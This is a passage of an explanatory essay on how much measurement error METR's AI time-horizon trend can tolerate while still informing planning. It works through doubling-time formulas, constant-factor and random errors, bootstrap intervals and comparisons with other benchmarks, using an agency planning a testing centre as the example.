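# How much measurement error an AI capability trend can tolerate and still inform planning

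## How a capability trend becomes a forecast date

Many forecasts of advanced AI begin with a capability trend, which is a line or curve that researchers fit to the measured capability of AI systems, plotted against their release dates. A forecaster picks a level of capability that matters, extends the line until it reaches that level, and reads off the date. A company might use the date to decide how early to begin work on safeguards, and a government might use it to decide when a new law has to be in force. Every measurement used to fit the line has an error, often a large one. Depending on the error, the date can shift very little or by years, so it helps to know each step between the test and the date.

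The best documented AI capability trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR measures capability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes with a stated probability (50% unless another is given). A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The hours describe the task's difficulty rather than how long the system works. According to METR's current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems typically finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

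### Timing people, testing machines

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 97 come from HCAST, whose software tasks take a person between one minute and 30 hours. Seven are eight-hour machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. The other 66 are single steps of 1 to 30 seconds, which METR wrote so it could also measure the weak models from before 2023. One of the shortest tasks is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another, using rules inferred from examples, takes a person 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours.

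METR first hired professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Each task's time rating is the geometric mean of the times for its successful attempts. This is an average taken on a logarithmic scale, so one very slow attempt does not dominate the result. For 21 tasks without such timings, METR used researchers' estimates.

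Then the AI systems attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, with software that let them use tools and run commands. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, an attempt succeeds if it reaches a threshold that represents human performance.

For each system this gives a cloud of points, with success rate on one axis and human time on the other. Success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, to those points:

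P(success) = σ( β × (log h − log t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve means finding the h and β that best match the results. When t equals h, log h − log t is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% point.

Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 80% success is four to six times shorter than the one at 50%. If the ratio is five, a system with a two-hour horizon succeeds four times in five on 24-minute tasks, and the same curve predicts that it succeeds about one time in eight on 20-hour tasks. The 50% figure is an average across tasks, and the success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. In METR's runs of GPT-5, an OpenAI model whose horizon was then estimated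 at a little over two hours, the system always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Fitting the line

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of 12 frontier models (the most capable of their time) against their release dates. The models ranged from GPT-2, released in 2019 with a horizon of two seconds, to o3, released in 2025 with a horizon of 110 minutes. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date.

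A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, because a logarithm turns multiplication into addition. Suppose the measured time horizon is 1, 2, 4 and then 8 hours at equally spaced dates. The increases grow from one hour to two to four, but the base-2 logarithms are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which rise by the same amount each time and so lie on a straight line. The slope of that line determines the doubling time, D, which is how long the horizon takes to double.

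For the 2025 data, the fitted doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. As a rough check using only the end points, growth from two seconds to 110 minutes is a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings, in a little over six years, which is about one doubling every 190 days. The fitted doubling time is longer because the line is fitted to all 12 models, and o3 lies above it. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves and found that the exponential fitted the same data much better than either.

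In January 2026 METR released a second edition, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had human timings for only five of those 31 and estimated the others. It re-measured 14 models and published three doubling times, which differ in the year where the line begins:

| Line begins in | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days |
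| 2023 | 131 days |
| 2024 | 89 days |

The first figure combines old and new estimates. METR did not re-measure any model from before 2023, so it kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The last figure is based on a short period. Estimates of individual horizons remain imprecise even with the larger suite. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, the estimate was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Two months later METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, so figures from before and after March 2026 are not quite comparable.

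The logistic curve also assumes that a task which takes a person ten times as long is always harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and estimates the relation between task length and difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. The estimated relation is close to METR's for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are factors of ten. Time Horizon 1.1 puts GPT-4 (2023) at about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) at 60, so AI systems crossed this easier range in the same years that the two faster doubling times are based on. Some of the apparent speed may therefore come from how the horizon is measured. Fithian's result does not establish how much,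 and the systems of 2026 are well past this range.

METR has since changed the test again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also calls those capabilities harder to measure, presented a new round of results on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than any in the original suite. Growth on tasks with automatically checkable answers still looks exponential, but the systems remain weaker at work that calls for judgment.

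### Reading off the date

To turn the line into a date, a forecaster needs a target, T: the time horizon taken to mark a milestone. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of human working time, about 167 hours, roughly the point at which a new employee starts to be useful. If H₀ is the horizon measured today and growth continues at the same rate, the horizon after t days is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

The milestone arrives when H(t) equals T. Setting the two equal and dividing by H₀ gives 2^(t/D) = T/H₀. Taking the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives t/D = log₂(T/H₀), and so

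milestone date = today + D × log₂(T/H₀)

The term log₂(T/H₀) is the number of remaining doublings, N. The formula multiplies N by the time each doubling takes.

If H₀ is 12 hours, the 167-hour target is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings away. Twelve hours is a round figure for a strong system of early 2026, and it is below the 16 hours above which METR called its measurements unreliable that May. Reaching the target takes 338 days (about 0.9 years) if the doubling time is 89 days, and 786 days (about 2.2 years) if it is 207 days. Both cases use the same measured horizon and target, so the difference of about 15 months comes entirely from the slope.

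"Today" in the formula means the date to which H₀ belongs, which for a measured system is its release date. A forecaster who combines last year's horizon with this year's date will get a milestone that is too late. The forecast also depends on whether H₀ is the latest system's own score or the value of the fitted line on that date. With o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 as the starting point and a doubling time of 207 days, the formula puts the one-month horizon at the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues extended the fitted line instead, and their central estimate was mid-2029. Because o3 scored above the line, a forecast that starts from the line has a shorter initial horizon and gives a later date.

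Kwa and colleagues' 80% confidence interval for the forecast date was about two years wide. It covers the limited number of tasks and models, the variation between runs, the noise in human timings and some choices of method. It leaves out any future change in the trend and whether success on these tasks carries over to real work. They regard those two omissions as the larger part of their uncertainty. They also calculated the date assuming that the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 would persist, which moved it to 2027 or even late 2026, though they had data on only seven frontier models from those years.

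### The tenfold claim

METR emphasized that H₀ is inside the logarithm, while D is outside it, when it announced the method in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) states that if the absolute measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, "that only changes the arrival time by around 2 years". The caption of the paper's main chart makes a more cautious claim, that even with a tenfold error, AI agents would within a decade be able to complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

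This is a strong claim for so rough a measurement, and it covers only errors that multiply every horizon by the same number. Errors can also vary randomly between measurements, distort the growth rate, or appear only when systems outgrow the test. The next four sections examine these errors one at a time, starting with the tenfold error.

Whether a two-year error is small depends on the planner. A forecast informs a plan if it would change at least one of the planner's choices. It can do that even when it is badly wrong about the date, but if the planner's decision is already settled, even a fairly accurate forecast is useless.

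Suppose a government agency wants a testing centre running by the time AI systems reach a one-month horizon, and the centre takes 18 months to build. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, the milestone is 11 months off, and the agency is already late and has to look for something smaller or faster. If it doubles every 207 days, the agency can wait nearly eight months before it starts building. The agency cannot choose well without knowing which doubling time is closer to the truth. If the centre takes three years to build, however, the agency should start at once under either doubling time, even though the two forecast dates are 15 months apart. The forecast still informs the plan, because without it the agency might have waited.

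## Errors that multiply every measurement by the same factor

The people METR pays to be timed on its tasks are usually new to the code and data. Someone doing similar work in an ordinary job would already know the background, so METR says on its results page that its human times are probably too long. If every time is too long by the same factor, every time horizon is too long by that factor too, because the logistic curve depends on the task time t and the horizon h only through the difference log h − log t. Doubling every t therefore doubles the best-fitting h and leaves the slope β unchanged.

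A constant-factor error makes every measured horizon the same multiple, k, of the real one. Measured horizons are ten times the real ones when k is 10 and a tenth of the real ones when k is 0.1.

An error that multiplies every measurement by the same factor cannot change the doubling time. Suppose METR measures time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours at equally spaced dates, and all four are ten times too high. The real horizons are then 6, 12, 24 and 48 minutes, which also double at every step. On a log₂ scale, dividing every horizon by k lowers each point by log₂(k), so the trend line keeps its slope.

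The date does change, because a lower line takes longer to reach the target. The real horizon today is H₀/k, so the number of doublings still to come is

log₂(T ÷ (H₀/k)) = log₂(T/H₀) + log₂(k)

The first term is N, the number of remaining doublings in the original forecast. The error adds another log₂(k) doublings, and each of them takes D days:

shift in the milestone date = D × log₂(k)

If the measured horizons are too high, k is above 1 and the milestone comes later than forecast. If they are too low, k is below 1, so log₂(k) is negative and the milestone comes earlier. The shift does not depend on H₀ or T, so the same error moves a near milestone and a distant one by the same number of days.

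### How large the factor might be

A tenfold error equals 3.32 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 10). At 207 days per doubling, that is a shift of 688 days, or 1.9 years, which matches METR's "around 2 years". With the shorter doubling times from Time Horizon 1.1, the shift falls to 1.2 years at 131 days and 0.8 years at 89 days.

Whether a factor of ten is a generous allowance depends on what the horizon is supposed to represent. Some choices in the method matter very little. For example, METR estimates that using an ordinary average of people's times instead of the geometric mean would make the times about 25% longer. At a doubling time of 207 days, that would bring the milestone forward by about two months.

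*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, carries the uncertainty in METR's human timings through to the horizons and their doubling time. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 207 days, that shifts the date of a milestone by about eight months. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raises the horizons by 28 to 47% and makes the milestone earlier. Correcting for the timed workers' lack of background would make it later, so even the direction of the overall error is uncertain.

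The factor is much larger when AI systems are compared with people who know the code well. Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors and the software's maintainers fix a small set of real problems in METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. If the same ratio held for longer work, a 12-hour horizon in contractor time would be between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours in maintainer time. At 207 days per doubling, the milestone in maintainer time would come 16 to 28 months later than the forecast. The ratio may not hold for longer work, because getting to know unfamiliar code takes up a larger share of a short task than of a long one.

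The definition of "80% success" can also change the measured horizon by roughly a factor of ten. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, another reanalysis, points out that the phrase has two reasonable meanings. It can mean that a system succeeds four times in five on a task of average difficulty for its length, which is roughly what METR calculates, or on a task picked at random from all those of that length. The very hard tasks lower the second success rate, so the second horizon is shorter. At 50% the two definitions agree.

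The factor can be even larger outside software. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. If those horizons also double every 207 days, they reach any given length three to nearly four years after software horizons do. A factor of ten comfortably covers METR's choice of averages or the differences between the people it timed. It is near the middle of the range for the gap between contractors and maintainers, and too small for some other kinds of work.

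### The largest factor a plan can bear

A planner can turn the formula round. Suppose a plan still works if the milestone date is wrong by up to W. Setting W equal to D × log₂(k) and solving for k gives

largest tolerable factor = 2^(W/D)

The table applies this to three doubling times from METR's data. The entries are arithmetic, not published estimates.

| Date error the plan can bear (W) | D = 207 days | D = 131 days | D = 89 days |
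|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 1 year | 3.4 | 6.9 | 17 |
| 2 years | 11.5 | 48 | 295 |

If a plan can tolerate a timing error of one year, the measured horizons can be too high or too low by a factor of 3.4 when the doubling time is 207 days, or 17 when it is 89 days. Doubling the tolerated timing error, W, squares this factor. A plan that can tolerate two years of error can absorb almost any constant-factor error that anyone has suggested for software tasks. If it can tolerate only six months and the doubling time is 207 days, the spread between people is enough to exceed the limit.

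The decision determines W, which is the time between the forecast date and the date at which the planner would do something different. For the agency whose testing centre takes 18 months to build, W is seven months, because the milestone is 11 months away at an 89-day doubling time. The measured horizon would have to be about five times too high for the centre to be ready in time. If it is only three times too high, the centre would still be late, and the agency would still need something smaller or faster. If it is ten times too high, the milestone is 21 months away and the centre would be ready nearly three months before it.

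How much error the decision about the three-year centre can tolerate depends on the doubling time. Under one doubling time, the measured horizon could be more than 300 times too high and the agency should still start building at once. If the doubling time is 207 days, however, the agency can wait once the measured horizon is 2.8 times too high, because the milestone is then more than three years away.

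### Years and shares of the time left

A shift of 1.9 years is small compared with a ten-year wait and large compared with a two-year one. The forecast wait is D × N, and dividing the shift by it gives

shift as a share of the time left = log₂(k) / N

D cancels, so this share depends only on the size of the error and the number of doublings that remain, not on how fast the horizon grows. It rises as AI systems get closer to the target.

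When METR made the tenfold claim in March 2025, the best systems had a horizon of about one hour. The 167-hour target was 7.4 doublings away, so a tenfold overstatement would have added about 45% to the wait. A year later, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at 11 hours and 59 minutes. The target is only 3.8 doublings away from 12 hours, so the same error adds about 87% to the wait. The waits below are also calculated from the formula.

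| Measured horizon | Doubling time | Forecast wait | Wait if the horizon is ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 207 days | 4.2 years | 6.1 years |
| 1 hour | 89 days | 1.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 12 hours | 207 days | 2.2 years | 4.0 years |
| 12 hours | 89 days | 0.9 years | 1.7 years |

Steep growth therefore limits how many years a tenfold error can move the forecast date, but the shift can still be large relative to the time left. A planner can tolerate that error when judging whether the milestone will come this decade or the next. It matters more when deciding which projects will fit into the remaining time, because the wait could be nearly twice as long as forecast.

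An error in the other direction leaves even less time. If a measured horizon of 12 hours is ten times too low, the real one is 120 hours and the target is less than half a doubling away, which is about six weeks at 89 days per doubling and a little over three months at 207. If the measured horizon is 16.7 hours, a tenth of the target, a tenfold overstatement doubles the wait, and a tenfold understatement means that AI systems have already reached the target. A horizon of 16.7 hours is also just above the level at which METR's measurements stop being reliable.

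### When the formula holds

The formula for the shift assumes the same error factor for every system, steady exponential growth and a fixed target.

There is good evidence that much of the error in METR's horizons is common to all the systems. Tasks that take people equally long can differ widely in how hard they are for AI. Kwa and colleagues point out that a test with too many of the easy ones raises every system's horizon together, which is why they are more confident in the slope than in any single horizon. Their comparison of success rates is further evidence, because the horizons at 80% success are much shorter than those at 50%, yet their doubling time, 204 days, is nearly the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%, including those that changed the horizons a great deal.

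Still, real corrections rarely multiply every measurement by the same factor. When METR (2026) re-measured older systems for Time Horizon 1.1, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes lowered the early part of the trend line and raised the later part, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, so errors that look harmless for individual systems can still change the slope.

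There may be other errors like this. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort long task times more than short ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that the gap between test results and real work is growing. If he is right, k for real work is rising over time, and the tolerance table is too optimistic for planning around real work.

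Steady growth matters because the extra doublings happen after the forecast date, at a pace nobody has yet observed. If the measured horizons are ten times too high, the real horizon reaches 167 hours only when the measured one reaches 1,670. The shift is the time the measured horizon takes to grow from 167 to 1,670 hours. The formula also treats every tenfold increase as taking the same amount of time. Fithian found an unusually easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which suggests that this was not true in the past, but it is a better approximation now that the best systems are well past that range.

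An error in the target has the same effect as an error in the horizon, since the forecast depends only on the ratio T/H₀. If the milestone requires a horizon of 1,670 hours, the date moves by the same 3.32 doublings. The two errors can cancel. Suppose all the human times are too long because the workers lacked background. If the target is a month of work by equally unprepared workers, T and H₀ are in the same units and the forecast date is right. The date is wrong only if the target is a month of work by an experienced employee.

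In January 2026 METR replied to critics who had read too much precision into its horizons. One of the researchers who led the original study wrote in the reply that he has "no idea" whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. If every horizon were uncertain by that ratio, the difference would equal six months of growth at 207 days per doubling. He considers the horizon of any particular model much less important than the growth rate, one doubling every six to seven months, and the date at which the trend reaches 167 hours, which he gives as 2030.

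This is a fair defence of the growth rate, which a constant-factor error does not change. It is a weaker defence of the date, because an error of a factor of ten in either direction would put the milestone anywhere from 2028 to 2032. That range may be precise enough for a research agenda but is too vague for an agency deciding when to start an 18-month project. The reply also includes a concern from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR. Long tasks are the ones that distinguish the newest systems from one another, and METR has mostly estimated their lengths. If those estimates are systematically too long or too short, the error is larger for recent systems than for old ones, and METR could be misjudging how much the trend sped up in 2025.

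## Random errors and the direction of the trend

Unlike a constant-factor error, which moves every point on METR's chart by the same amount, random errors move each point separately. One system's horizon might be measured at three times its real value and the next one's at half. Any single horizon is then unreliable, but a line through many of them can still show clearly that capability is rising, because the errors partly cancel while the growth accumulates from year to year.

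How much error is left in the slope depends on three numbers. Let σ be the standard deviation of the errors, in doublings, so that about two thirds of the measurements lie within σ of the real value. A typical error of a factor of two means σ = 1, and a typical error of a factor of ten means σ = 3.3. The standard error of a fitted slope, which is the typical distance between the fitted slope and the real one, is σ divided by the square root of the summed squared distances of the release dates from their mean. For n evenly spaced measurements over S years, that works out as

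standard error = σ / ( S × √( n(n+1) / (12(n−1)) ) )

in doublings a year. The formula assumes that the errors are equally large and independent of one another. The table applies it to four sets of measurements.

| Measurements | Typical error of 2× | Typical error of 10× |
|---|---|---|
| 12 models over 6 years | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| 6 models over 6 years | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 12 models over 1 year | 0.92 | 3.1 |
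| 6 models over 1 year | 1.2 | 4.0 |

METR's first dataset covers roughly twelve models over six years, and its trend doubles every 207 days, or 1.76 times a year. Even if the time horizons were typically wrong by a factor of ten, that growth would be about 3.5 standard errors above zero. If capability had been flat, errors of that size would produce a line this steep less than once in a thousand tries.

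The length of the period affects the trend's standard error far more than the number of models does. Halving the number of models over six years raises the standard error by about a third, while fitting the original number into one year multiplies it by six. Kwa and colleagues report that METR's exploratory work had this problem: models from 2023 and 2024 gave a doubling time of about six months with very wide error bars, and the 2024 models alone gave about three months. METR solved it with tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, which extended the trend line back to 2019.

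Those early horizons can be very rough. In its reply to critics, METR says it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds. In the formula's evenly spaced example, a sixfold error like this in the earliest of the 12 points changes the growth rate by 0.18 doublings a year, or about a tenth. But on a line through six models in one year, the same error would change it by 1.8 doublings a year.

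### A certain direction and an uncertain date

A slope can be clearly above zero and still be a poor guide to timing. With typical tenfold errors, the 95% interval for METR's long trend would run from about 0.8 to 2.8 doublings a year. A trend starting at a one-hour horizon would then take anywhere from 2.7 to 9.7 years to reach the 167-hour target, so a planner would not know whether to expect it within one budget cycle or three.

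METR's points lie much closer to their line than this. According to Kwa and colleagues, the line accounts for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. With 12 models, that puts the estimated growth rate more than 15 standard errors above zero. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates are used only to plot the horizons, not to estimate them, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding rather than a product of the method. Their reanalysis of METR's data does not challenge that finding. At doubling times within METR's 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, going from a one-hour horizon to the target would take between 3.4 and 4.9 years.

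The recent rate is harder to estimate. Suppose a forecaster has six models from a single year, typical errors of a factor of two and a fitted doubling time of 89 days, or 4.1 doublings a year. The standard error is 1.2 doublings a year, about 30% of the growth rate. If the milestone is 3.8 doublings away, the central estimate is that it will be reached in 11 months, and one standard error either way gives 9 to 16 months. The agency's testing centre takes 18 months to build, so it would be late in all these cases. But the 95% interval extends down to 1.8 doublings a year. At that rate the milestone is 26 months away, and the agency can wait eight months before it starts building. That is also the average rate since 2019, so a forecaster with data like these could barely tell that growth had sped up.

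METR's real data are better than that. Its line since 2024 covers nearly two years, which by itself halves the standard error. But METR gave no interval for the 89-day figure. For the line since 2023, it gave 129 to 211 days on the original tasks and 107 to 161 days on Time Horizon 1.1. The new estimate of 131 days falls inside the old interval, which is limited reassurance because that interval describes how far the result might move with an entirely new set of tasks. Since 155 of the 228 tasks carried over from the old suite, 53 of them revised, chance alone would probably have moved the result less.

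### Errors that all the systems share

Using its first task suite, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is 11 times the lower end, and a horizon that doubles every 207 days takes about two years to grow that much. The interval for the doubling time is narrower, with an upper end only 1.4 times the lower end.

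Both intervals come from a bootstrap, which uses the existing test to simulate having written a different one. A program draws task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. It recalculates the result and repeats the procedure thousands of times. Each interval contains the middle 95% of the results.

Draws with many tasks that are easy for AI raise most horizons together, so the measured horizon of a system, on a logarithmic scale, is the sum of three parts:

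measured log₂ horizon = real log₂ horizon + shared error + the system's own error

The shared error widens the interval around each system's horizon but, like any constant-factor error, doesn't change the slope. If three quarters of the error variance is shared, the errors specific to each system have half the standard deviation of the total error, so the standard error of the slope is half what the individual intervals would suggest.

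A large part of the measurement error is probably shared across models. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models in which tasks they complete, though some of this only reflects that long tasks are hard for all of them. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its time-horizon estimates, often a factor of two in each direction.

Some errors affect only one system. When METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, most 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the fall came from a few machine-learning problems on which it did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the fall simply shows how much a handful of tasks can change an estimate.

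Other errors affect neighbouring systems but not distant ones. Tasks that take seconds largely determine GPT-2's horizon, and tasks that take an hour or more largely determine o3's. If the short tasks in the sample happen to be easy, only the early part of the line rises, which makes the line flatter. This is probably why METR's interval for the doubling time, roughly plus or minus 19%, is about twice as wide as the one the formula gives for independent errors with twofold 95% intervals.

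All these intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because they treat the human times as exact. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives the same warning about its own intervals. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Every system faces the same tasks with the same time ratings, so the systems also share much of this error. METR found that adding random noise to the human times had little effect on the trend.

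Published forecasts differ in which errors they cover. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extends METR's trend to tasks that take a working day, week, month and year. It calculates its date ranges by resampling the models 10,000 times while keeping the tasks fixed, and it states that the ranges leave out the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks. A narrow range of this kind shows that no single model determines the forecast, but a different set of tasks might still give a different date.

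### Telling two systems apart

Some critics of METR's chart object that its intervals are too wide to separate systems released a year or more apart. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and the clearly more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, yet their intervals overlap. These critics argue that the test is therefore too noisy to measure progress.

Overlapping intervals are a poor test of whether two systems differ. If each interval reaches a factor of two in both directions, they overlap until the estimates are a factor of four apart. Two systems with equal real horizons would rarely produce estimates nearly that far apart, because one estimate would have to be too high by almost a factor of two and the other too low by almost as much. With independent errors, a factor of 2.7 between the estimates is already significant at the 95% level. If three quarters of the error variance is shared, a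 factor of 1.6 is enough. METR bootstraps each system's interval separately, so the error bars on the chart don't show how much error the systems share. In its reply to critics, METR claims only that comparisons between models are a bit more precise than the individual intervals suggest, so 2.7 is the safer figure.

If the horizon doubles every 207 days, it grows by a factor of 3.4 in a year, so the test can usually separate two systems released a year apart. It cannot separate most systems released three months apart, because the horizon grows by a factor of only about 1.4 in that time, or 2 if it doubles every 89 days.

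The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt rankings of the newest models and confident claims about the latest few months, and to be cautious about the speed-up since 2024. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was significantly above the long-run trend line (p = 0.006), but they did not rule out that the faster recent trend was noise.

The long-term trend can be seen without distinguishing between neighbouring models. The measured horizon grew about 3,300-fold from GPT-2 to o3. If GPT-2's horizon were really ten times longer than measured and o3's ten times shorter, the horizon would still have grown about 33-fold. Errors could produce the whole trend from flat capability only if they rose steadily with release date, which random errors do not do.

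### Whether other measures agree

A second measure adds confidence only to the extent that its errors are independent of those in the first. Averaging two equally precise estimates reduces the standard error by 29% if their errors are independent, but by only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

By this standard, the agreement between METR's doubling times at 50% and 80% success is weak confirmation. For each model, both horizons come from a single two-parameter curve fitted to the same attempts at the same tasks. The many reanalyses of METR's data also use its tasks and human timings, so they can check the calculations but not the tasks or timings themselves.

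SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of real problems from open-source software, is a more independent check. It has its own tasks and time estimates, although METR's researchers analysed it with the same method and some of the same models. Kwa and colleagues again found exponential growth, so the direction of the trend was the same, but the doubling time was around 70 days, about half the 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. They suspect that the benchmark's time estimates are too short for the easiest problems, which would make the older models look worse than they were.

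The broadest alternative is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines results from 59 benchmarks into one score for each of 264 models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, which places models and benchmarks on a single numerical scale. The current version expects a model with capability C to score

expected score = σ( α × (C − D) )

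on a benchmark of difficulty D. Here σ is the S-shaped function from METR's curve, not the size of an error, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A program estimates every C, D and α together from the scores alone. METR takes a task's difficulty from human working time, whereas the index infers a benchmark's difficulty from which models do well on it.

Epoch AI's index also shows capability rising, and it doesn't use human timings, so errors in METR's timings cannot directly produce its trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning these two scores, so the 20-point gap is a choice of units, and the data determine only which model is higher. The 90% intervals for all other models describe their position relative to this pair.

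The two measures also overlap. METR's time horizon and SWE-bench Verified are both among the index's 59 benchmarks, and many of the same models appear in both measures. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise models for particular benchmarks, which would inflate the index. Training aimed at automatically checkable tasks could similarly raise METR's horizons. The index also leaves out models from before 2023, so it cannot be used to confirm the early part of METR's trend.

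The index's evidence about the rate is weaker still. At its launch, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. A forecaster could use that ratio to convert gains on the index into a doubling time, but the estimate would not be independent because the ratio comes from METR's data. Epoch warns that the slope of the index has no meaning by itself and that only changes in the slope show faster or slower progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* goes further and argues that the spacing of the scores depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. Stretching part of the scale would not change the order of the models or the direction of the trend, but it could make steady progress look like a speed-up.

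## Errors that change the measured growth rate

A forecaster multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings still to come, so an error in the doubling time counts once for every doubling that remains. If the real doubling time is δD days longer than the measured one, then

shift in the milestone date = N × δD

If the real doubling time is 30 days longer than measured, a forecast made from a one-hour horizon puts the 167-hour milestone about seven months too early, because the milestone is 7.4 doublings away. From a 12-hour horizon, with 3.8 doublings left, the forecast is less than four months too early. A constant-factor error would move both dates by the same amount.

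Kwa and colleagues compare the two kinds of error using o1, an OpenAI model from 2024 with a time horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of one working month was about eight doublings away. At the 218 days per doubling they use in this example, AI systems would reach it 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's real horizon were half as long, that would add one doubling, or 0.6 years. If the real doubling time were twice as long, that would add 4.8 years.

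The comparison is a little unfair, because METR is much less likely to be wrong by a factor of two about the long-run doubling time than about a single horizon. Its 95% interval for the doubling time extends about 19% either way, while twofold errors in a single horizon are common. Over eight doublings, a 19% error in the doubling time shifts the date by 0.9 years, compared with 0.6 years for a twofold error in the horizon. The horizon error shifts the date more when fewer than about five doublings are left, as was already the case for the best systems of early 2026. But many forecasters now use the recent growth rate, which is far less certain than the long-run one.

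The agency whose testing centre takes 18 months to build will finish it in time only if the real doubling time is at least 144 days. At that rate, the horizon doubles 3.8 times in 18 months, starting from 12 hours. Of METR's three published doubling times, two (89 and 131 days) are shorter than 144 days and one (197 days) is longer.

### Long tasks with the wrong length

An error changes the measured growth rate when it affects strong systems more than weak ones, or the reverse. Task lengths are an obvious place to look for such errors, because an error confined to the long tasks moves only the recent end of the trend line.

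Suppose METR has the right lengths for its short tasks, but people need only a third of the recorded time for its longest ones. The first horizon on the line is then right and the last is three times too high. If the measured horizon grew by a factor of R over the period, the real one grew by only R/3 in the same time, and

real doubling time = measured doubling time × log₂(R) / log₂(R/3)

The table applies this to four amounts of growth. The calculation uses only the two ends of the line.

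| Measured growth | Real growth | Real doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000-fold | 3,333-fold | 14% longer than measured |
| 100-fold | 33-fold | 31% longer |
| 12-fold | 4-fold | 79% longer |
| 4-fold | 1.3-fold | nearly five times as long |

METR uses the reasoning behind the first row in its reply to critics. Its task lengths span roughly a factor of 10,000, so even errors that rise or fall with task length should have little effect on the doubling time. The arithmetic supports this, since a threefold error over that range changes the doubling time from 207 days to 235, which is still inside METR's interval of 166 to 240.

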